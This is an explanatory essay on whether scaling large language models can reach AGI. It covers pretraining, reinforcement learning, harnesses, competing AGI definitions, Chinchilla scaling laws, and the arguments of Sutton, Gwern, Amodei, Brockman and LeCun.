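# Can scaling large language models alone produce AGI, and has the field turned from breakthroughs to products?

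## What "scaling", "LLM alone" and "AGI" mean in this dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that could do the whole range of mental work that people do. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, that learns to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For several years developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling them, which means building larger networks and using more data and computing power to train them. Researchers disagree about whether scaling can produce AGI, and sceptics hold that AGI will not arrive as an enhanced LLM. A second claim, often made alongside the sceptics' claim, is that the field has moved from fundamental advances to product refinement and benchmark gains. Either claim could be true without the other. Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning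 papers on YouTube, made the second claim when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Much of this dispute is about what words mean. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few months earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had written in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) that AGI was not even close and would not come this decade. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test. Marcus gave a very demanding definition, so the two men may not be contradicting each other.

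### How developers make a current model

How a model responds to the prompt "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers" depends on how many stages of training it has gone through.

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network works through very large amounts of text, code and other data and practises a single exercise, which is to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the start of somebody's median function, up to "sorted(", it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program looks up which token did follow and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network guessed. For a text of N tokens:

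loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of ln p(token | everything before it)

If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, that token contributes 1.39 to the total. At 0.5 it contributes 0.69, and at 1 it contributes nothing. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

A model fresh from pretraining has learned a lot about medians but doesn't reliably answer requests. Asked for a Python function that returns the median, it may well continue with "Write a Python function that returns the mode", because such requests often appear in lists of exercises. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. In instruction tuning, a form of post-training, they train the model on requests paired with good answers, and it then replies with a function. The function might sort the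 list and pick the middle entry, which is wrong when the list has an even number of entries.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks targets errors of this kind. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, and an automatic checker runs each one to see, for instance, whether the function returns 2.5 for the list 1, 3, 2, 4. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on the test result, so an attempt can earn it without resembling anything a person wrote. "It only predicts the next word" has therefore become a poor description of how these models are trained, even though they still produce their output one token at a time.

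Then training stops and the weights stay fixed. Developers can still improve the model's answers by using more inference compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. On the median problem, the model might write out a page of reasoning that covers the empty list as a separate case. It can also make several attempts at once. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, called a system card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel computation at answer time.

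The harness is the software that surrounds all this and gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex, the harness opens the user's project, lets the model edit files, runs the tests, feeds the error messages back and repeats the process. The harness can also supply a kind of memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. On long jobs, developers had relied on compressing earlier work into a summary, which could lose the reason a fix had failed. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that keeps notes from one window to the next, without changing the network's weights, and lets the model search the older windows.

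"Scaling" first meant pretraining a bigger network on more data with more compute, guided by scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that predict the loss from those quantities. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning and inference compute. When someone says scaling no longer works, they may mean only pretraining, and those who disagree may be thinking of reinforcement learning and inference compute.

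### Three readings of "LLM alone"

"LLM alone" can mean only a larger next-token predictor, which can be called the pretraining-only reading. The trained-model reading also includes post-training and inference compute, and the whole-system reading includes all of these plus the harness.

On the whole-system reading, Codex running GPT-6 Astra counts as an LLM alone, including its stored notes and test runs. On the trained-model reading, Astra counts but Codex does not, because engineers wrote the note-keeping and test-running as ordinary software. On the pretraining-only reading, even Astra does not count, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits reinforcement learning and alignment work as well as pretraining.

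How much hangs on the harness varies. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The effects in *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 physical-engineering tasks, are mostly smaller. Across seven harnesses Claude Opus 5.5 ranged only from 47.3% to 50.6%, though Gemini 4 Argon ranged from 31.1% to 43.2%. Changing the model mattered far more: Qwen3 Coder 480B never got above 6.2% in any of them. (Claude Opus 5.5 also graded part of the answers, its own included. That is a reason for care when comparing models, and less of one when comparing harnesses around the same model.)

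The narrowest and broadest readings of "LLM alone" each make one side's case too easy. If the term means pretraining only, sceptics are attacking a kind of system that the leading laboratories no longer offer as their best. If it means the whole system, the optimists' claim is hard to refute, because the harness may contain anything, including a theorem prover or a separately trained simulator of the physical world. The success of such a system would not show whether the LLM had been enough.

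There is still a reasonable case for counting the harness, since people also work with tools. A reader's comment under Benjamin Todd's essay *Do we already have AGI?* points out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without. Todd is not persuaded by the related argument that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only the scaffolding is missing. Some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill, and he considers building the missing scaffolding a big part of the challenge.

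### Definitions of AGI

The threshold for AGI varies just as much. Todd traces the term "AGI" to Ben Goertzel, who used it around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI such as chess programs, although Mark Gubrud gave an early definition in 1997. Also in 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition gave the field a direction but set no threshold for AGI.

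DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg now uses two thresholds for AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. In his proposed test for AGI, a system must pass all the typical human tasks, and teams with full access to its details must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

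Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, uses "AGI" for something close to Legg's upper threshold. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks that Marcus transcribed and endorsed, he said AGI should exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can." His examples were Einstein's general relativity and the new kinds of art that Picasso and Mozart created, and he added the physical skill of elite athletes. No single person meets this standard. Hassabis and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, could therefore agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

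OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that one would rather hire the AI for almost any job, and he thinks the definition clearly hasn't been met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some forecasters go further and define their target by its measurable effect on the whole economy. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that economic and benchmark-based definitions weaken a term that used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

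*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define the term. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which scores on ability tests rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The score excludes physical skill and economic value. Marcus is a co-author, so the definition does not come only from optimists.

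| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Find the net force on an object at constant speed | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
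| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, with 13 of those points coming from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. About a third of the rise therefore reflects new kinds of input and output. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solves open research problems gains no points there. Hendrycks and colleagues grade by hand, concede that other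 weightings would be reasonable and warn against relying on the total. They write that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

Scores for newer models are scarce. In August 2026 the definition's official page, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores in the original tables. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 in a harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach full marks. Since 57% is the score of a model from August 2025, it would be misleading to quote it as the state of the art.

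Todd's remark about memory points to a weakness in the definition. One of its test questions asks for a grocery list mentioned earlier, which an agent that stores notes could provide. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "capability contortions" when a system relies on a huge context window, or on searching a database, to make up for memory it lacks. They suggest that real long-term memory might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the weights. The test questions therefore measure only what a system does, although the commentary is also concerned with how it does it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only perform on request.

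### Where the readings and the definitions meet

| | Pretraining only | Trained model | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Few defenders | Disputed | Disputed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100 points | Blocked by fixed weights | Blocked by fixed weights | Turns on whether stored notes count as memory |
| OpenAI's economic definition | Few defenders | Most jobs need tools as well | Disputed; closest to what laboratories sell |
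| Hassabis's "all" | Few defenders | The sceptics' usual target | Disputed; needs robots too |

Public arguments often switch between cells of the table. Optimists usually have in mind an agent with tools that does most of what an office worker does, which belongs in the right-hand column at one of the lower bars. Sceptics usually have in mind the middle column and Hassabis's bar, and ask whether a trained network could come up with relativity. Both could be right. Their factual disagreement is over minimal AGI and the 100-point score, in the middle and right-hand columns. They disagree about whether a network whose weights stay fixed, with or without an external store of notes, can do everything that an ordinary educated adult does over weeks and months.

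### Slower gains, product work and a ceiling

People tend to conflate three further claims, none of which entails another: that capability gains have slowed, that effort has moved to products, and that the present method has a ceiling somewhere below AGI. The first is about the rate of progress, the second about where money and staff go, and the third about what the method can ever do.

Gains can slow for reasons unrelated to scaling. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI gave up its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A year of such decisions would make progress look slower to the public, but it would not show that scaling had reached a limit or that researchers had left to work on apps.

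Models can improve quickly until they reach a ceiling. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, they could climb steadily from 57 to 90 while memory storage stayed at zero, and then stop improving. A ceiling also does not imply a turn to products, because a laboratory that believed in one would have a good reason to spend more on basic research.

Product work doesn't necessarily slow progress either. The notes in Codex are a product feature and may well make the agent more capable. Todd expects automated coding to bring in revenue that pays for further research. A company may also put half its staff on products just because they sell, which doesn't change the limits of the underlying method.

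One claim can still be evidence for another, given an extra premise. Slower gains are evidence of a ceiling only if compute, data and effort kept growing while the returns shrank. Product work is evidence of slower gains only if it displaces research rather than financing it.

The ceiling claim also depends on what counts as "the present method". Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances into three sizes: business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think most of the missing points need only engineering and lasting memory needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja helped write the definition, and their grading is a judgement about work nobody has done yet. Even if they are right, people will disagree about whether LLMs hit a ceiling, depending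 on whether they regard the new memory mechanism as part of an LLM or as a different kind of system.

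## The case that scaling is enough

People who hold that scaling is enough expect the present method to reach AGI before it hits any limit. They base this on the history of AI, in which more computing power has repeatedly beaten clever programming, and on formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as the model grows. But the formulas predict only loss, so proponents still have to show that lower loss leads to general intelligence.

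### The Bitter Lesson

The historical part of the case comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and argues that general methods that exploit computation have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Adding expert knowledge works best when a researcher's computing power is fixed, but the amount available soon grows.

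Chess is Sutton's clearest example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game into their machines, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search instead. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that keep improving with more computation, and named search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit.

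Optimists treat LLMs as another example of the bitter lesson, since nobody programs grammar or history into a transformer. Sutton himself disagrees. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he grants that LLMs use massive computation, but he also sees them as a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to be superseded by systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, and he would count that as another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel asks why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then train it on experience. Sutton answers that this is possible in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. He speculates that researchers get locked into the approach they began with.

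Sutton's 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", is closer to his present view than to the optimists'. In its last paragraph, he calls for agents that can discover as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. Still, the lesson is a pattern drawn from a few cases, and LLMs fit either side's interpretation of it.

### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the case for language models in particular in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well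 on all the data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind at the time, compute matters a great deal, but people still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

Gwern argues that practice at predicting text would produce intelligence because the last, smallest improvements in prediction require the most intelligence. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and the remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. Always writing "she" after a woman's name, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or keeping track of who is deceiving whom at a dinner party, lowers it by far less. Gwern estimates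 that people reach about 0.7 bits, and a model that matched them would need whatever people use to predict text, including common sense and logic.

Gwern admits that this argument used to feel like a magic trick to him. He thought a low enough loss might require intelligence but still be out of reach, because there might not be enough text or the network might use its capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss stayed on the same curve as that of smaller models.

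### The scaling laws

That curve came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model grows, meaning that every tenfold increase in size shrinks the loss by the same fraction. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers roughly followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

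DeepMind researchers then found that the advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's group had used the same training schedule for every model, regardless of the amount of data, which made the shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's group trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

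They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With their constants it reads:

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The exponents determine how fast the penalties shrink: a tenfold increase in N cuts the size penalty to 46% of its former value, and a tenfold increase in D cuts the data penalty to 52%. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten costs a hundred times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

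| | Chinchilla | Ten times the size and data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Size penalty | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Data penalty | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.113 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.921 | 1.806 |

A hundred times the compute halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 6%. The (geometric) average probability the model gives the correct token rises from 14.6% to 16.4%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18.4%. This looks like a small gain for so much more compute, unless Gwern is right about how much intelligence it takes to remove the last bits of loss.

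The constants themselves needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots on a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The software that did the original fitting had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The faulty constants implied an ideal of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The re-fit gives about 20:

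L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the reducible loss in the example falls by somewhat more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069, so the broad picture is the same. But the two fits' estimates of the floor E differ by 0.124, which is more than the gain either fit predicts from a hundred times the compute. The formulas therefore give a very uncertain estimate of how much room for improvement is left.

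Scaling laws are more reliable as a guide to dividing a training budget between parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters and finds that it varies with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If the exponents α and β are about equal, the ratio hardly changes as the budget grows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model, so many developers now deliberately train a smaller model on far more text to make it cheaper to use.

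### From lower loss to AGI

The full argument has three steps:

1. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute.
2. Abilities improve as loss falls.
3. Enough abilities add up to AGI.

Researchers have measured the fall in loss only within a limited range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so even the Chinchilla column in the table lies outside that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well this type of formula extrapolates. The formula described the original data well, but its predictions were worse for runs that used much more compute, and they worsened as the gap in compute grew.

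The link from loss to abilities has some direct support. Chinchilla and Gopher cost the same to train, and the one with the better-chosen size and data did better almost everywhere. Nobody has a formula that converts a given loss into particular abilities, however. Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would take the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, asked what a model like that would be able to do, and answered, "I don't know." (He also reckoned that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. His figure for GPT-2 is in bits, while the one for GPT-3 comes from a formula in natural logarithms, and in the same units the drop is about a quarter.)

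A dispute over "emergent abilities" bears on whether such a conversion is possible. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the small models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. If abilities generally arrive like this, researchers can't use a smooth loss curve to predict which ones will come next.

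Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time answers 0.1% of such questions correctly. At 80% per token it answers 11% correctly, and at 95% it answers 60%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and his co-authors used scores that give partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

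This helps the optimists because it suggests that abilities build up gradually before they become visible, but it doesn't give them a forecast. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is 80% correct, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. To predict that score, a researcher would need to know the per-token accuracy on that task, which can't be determined from the average loss over all text.

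The final step, from many abilities to AGI, is pure extrapolation and depends on the definition of AGI. An early sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that bigger models would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but predicted that little would come of it. That prediction looks wrong for mathematics, where GPT-5 got full marks on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. But GPT-5 was also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so the post may still be right about models that only predict text. Almost all abilities can also improve while one that AGI requires does not, as happened with long-term memory storage on the same scale.

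### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Confidence in larger pretraining runs wavered in late 2024. In their December essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor date the change to a burst of news reports about a month earlier. By then OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, which gave believers in scaling two more things to scale: the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering. OpenAI's charts showed the model's score on a mathematics contest rising steadily with the logarithm of each.

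Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he has long held this view. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, he describes a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that ingenious new methods matter very little, and that what matters is the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers stable. Suitable objectives include predicting the next token and earning a reward for reaching a goal. Amodei says that Anthropic sees scores rise log-linearly with reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, which means each doubling of the training adds about the same number of points, so every further gain takes more training than the one before.

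Amodei also expects reinforcement learning to generalise as pretraining did. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts and did badly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and began to generalise. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei thinks this, together with what a model can learn inside its context window, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He puts the chance of that at 90% within ten years and about 50% within one to three. About half of his remaining doubt about the ten-year forecast concerns work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The other half concerns upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories.

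Greg Brockman was more categorical around the start of April 2026. He told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, saying "it is going to go to AGI." He put the company 70–80% of the way there, and five months later he said that, for him, AGI had arrived. His "text models" include speech and image generation built on the GPT architecture, but not the Sora video models, which he calls a different branch of the technology. He also said that it was "no longer just about the model" and that the harness now matters too. On the readings set out earlier, his claim is therefore about the whole system, and his confidence is weak evidence about the trained model by itself.

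One can object that adding reinforcement learning changes the claim, because the argument from the last bits was about predicting text. If developers can add a new kind of training whenever the old kind yields smaller gains, and still call the result scaling, it is hard to see what could count against the hypothesis. The evidence from pretraining also doesn't automatically apply to reinforcement learning. Patel told Amodei that pretraining had publicly known trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Pretraining loss averages over a vast range of human writing, but a reinforcement-learning score measures success on tasks that developers chose. Patel also asked why companies were building special environments to teach models to use Slack and other individual programs if a system that could learn such things on the fly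 was close.

Defenders reply that pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference are three ways of using compute on one architecture. Brockman says gains at each stage multiply, because a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it practises and so learns faster. Amodei says Anthropic wants breadth from the special environments, as it did from web text, and isn't trying to cover every skill. This wider claim about scaling also predates the trouble with pretraining. Gwern's essay had already imagined a transformer a hundred times larger than GPT-3 as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent that practises thousands of tasks, including coding.

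So critics are unfair to say that believers invented the wider claim to rescue the old one. The turn to reinforcement learning doesn't prove that pretraining had failed, either, since reinforcement learning may have brought more improvement for the same money. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because the formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann don't directly support the wider claim. That claim rests largely on score curves that companies chose to publish and on what their executives report. Much now depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over. Patel suspected that Amodei was cautious about uncheckable tasks because he had some doubt about carry-over.

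### "AI scaling myths"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. In *AI scaling myths* (June 2024), written when the case for scaling was still mostly about pretraining, they argued that people who thought scaling was predictable had misread the research, that developers seemed to be near the limit of high-quality training data, and that the market was pushing developers toward smaller models.

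Their point about predictability has held up best. The laws still predict loss rather than abilities, and even the loss predictions become less accurate the further they are extrapolated. The prediction about size has partly come true. Developers train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends to save on running costs, and Brockman says that over the previous two years OpenAI learned to weigh those costs against raw pretraining capability. In the same interview, though, he looks forward to a new base model code-named Spud and talks about the "big model smell" that people notice in more capable systems. Cheap small models have evidently not stopped OpenAI from pursuing ambitious pretraining runs.

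The essay's subtitle said that scaling would run out and left open only when. Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains. By his account, scaling hadn't run out by then, but the forecast gave no date, so this doesn't refute it. A later section looks at measurements of whether data has become the binding limit. Since 2024, the leading laboratories have acted as if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about pretraining, since none of them relies on it alone. It remains open whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about models that are also trained with reinforcement learning and given time to reason before answering.

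## The case that an enhanced LLM will not become AGI

Many researchers share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI experts, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The figure dates from March 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and it doesn't show why the experts were doubtful.

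Four well-known sceptics give very different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks text contains too little information about the world. Richard Sutton thinks a system can't become intelligent by imitating people. Gary Marcus thinks statistical approximation breaks down on unfamiliar problems unless the system also uses symbols. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks the field has mistaken skill for intelligence. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet now have companies pursuing their own alternatives, so they have a stake in the answer, as OpenAI's executives do.

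### LeCun's data comparison

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that developers use to train an LLM with what a four-year-old has seen. His recent talks use roughly these figures:

text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 6–9 × 10^13 bytes

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A small child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeCun concludes that text is too scarce, and too narrow a channel, for a system to learn how the world works from it.

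The multiplication is right, and 16,000 hours comes to a plausible 11 hours a day. But LeCun's estimate of how much data the optic nerves carry has varied by a factor of 20. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version that assumed 10 bytes a second for each of two million nerve fibres, or 20 MB a second, which put the child ahead by a factor of 50. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked that rate and found an estimate closer to 2 MB a second. In *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, LeCun puts the rate at about 1 MB a second.

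| What is counted | Text for an LLM | Four years of childhood | Child's total ÷ LLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, with vision at 20 MB/s | about 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 50 |
| Bytes, with vision at 2 MB/s | 6–9 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Bytes, with vision at 1 MB/s | about 10^14 | 5.8 × 10^13 | about 0.6 |
| Words | 15–22 trillion | at most 105 million | less than 1/140,000 |

The last row uses a calculation from *AI Learning Efficiency*, which assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a figure it calls ludicrously high. Even so, the model has been trained on over a hundred thousand times more words than the child has heard. This means that LLMs learn inefficiently from language, which is a separate criticism from LeCun's complaint that language is the wrong material.

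LeCun has drawn the same conclusion whether the child had received 50 times as much data as the LLM or roughly the same amount, so the exact ratio can't matter much to him. It probably shouldn't, because bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At 2 MB a second, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 120 MB, nearly all of it the same. According to Le's notes, LeCun's answer is that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next token, needs this redundancy. He has a point, since a learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. The retina has also discarded most of the raw image before the optic nerve carries anything. Still, a second minute of wall adds another 120 MB to the total and teaches the child very little. Text contains far more to learn per byte, because people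 write down what they have already worked out. One sentence about the boiling point of water can replace a lot of time spent watching water boil.

People born blind are another problem for the argument, because they get none of those 10^14 bytes and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. LeCun could reply that touch, hearing and movement also teach children about objects without words, so contact with the physical world may be essential even if sight is not. Many people find that plausible, but the optic nerve calculation no longer supports it.

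Developers now train on images and video as well as text, but LeCun doesn't think this will let them carry on scaling, because the scarcity of text isn't the only problem. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, he describes attempts to "tokenize the world" by cutting video into small squares and treating each square like a word. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, the model can't predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average.

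However, the blur depends on the training method. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right. A model that minimises the average squared error will draw a faint ball on each side. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in small steps, draws a whole ball on one side because it generates one possible future instead of averaging them. Sharp video is therefore possible. LeCun could still be right that a model wastes most of its capacity when it has to reproduce every leaf and carpet thread, but that inefficiency wouldn't make the approach impossible.

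### LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that LLMs are bound to fail at long answers because they write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If these mistakes are independent of one another and the model can never recover from one, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is

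P = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With one fatal error per thousand tokens, a model would almost never finish a job that took ten thousand.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model can't recover from errors. Patel told Sutton that a model working on a mathematics problem will write out an approach, identify it as wrong and start again. Suppose a model makes one error per thousand tokens but corrects 99% of them. Its effective error rate is then 0.001%, and its chance of producing 10,000 tokens with no uncorrected errors rises from 0.005% to about 90%.

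The formula is still exponential after this change, so any model that misses a fixed share of its errors will fail at a long enough task. How long the task must be depends on the kind of work. A coding agent can hardly overlook a failed test, but a wrong date in a biography looks just like a right one, and the model may base several paragraphs on it. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor description of a reasoning model with a test suite, though it is a fair description of a model that never checks its work.

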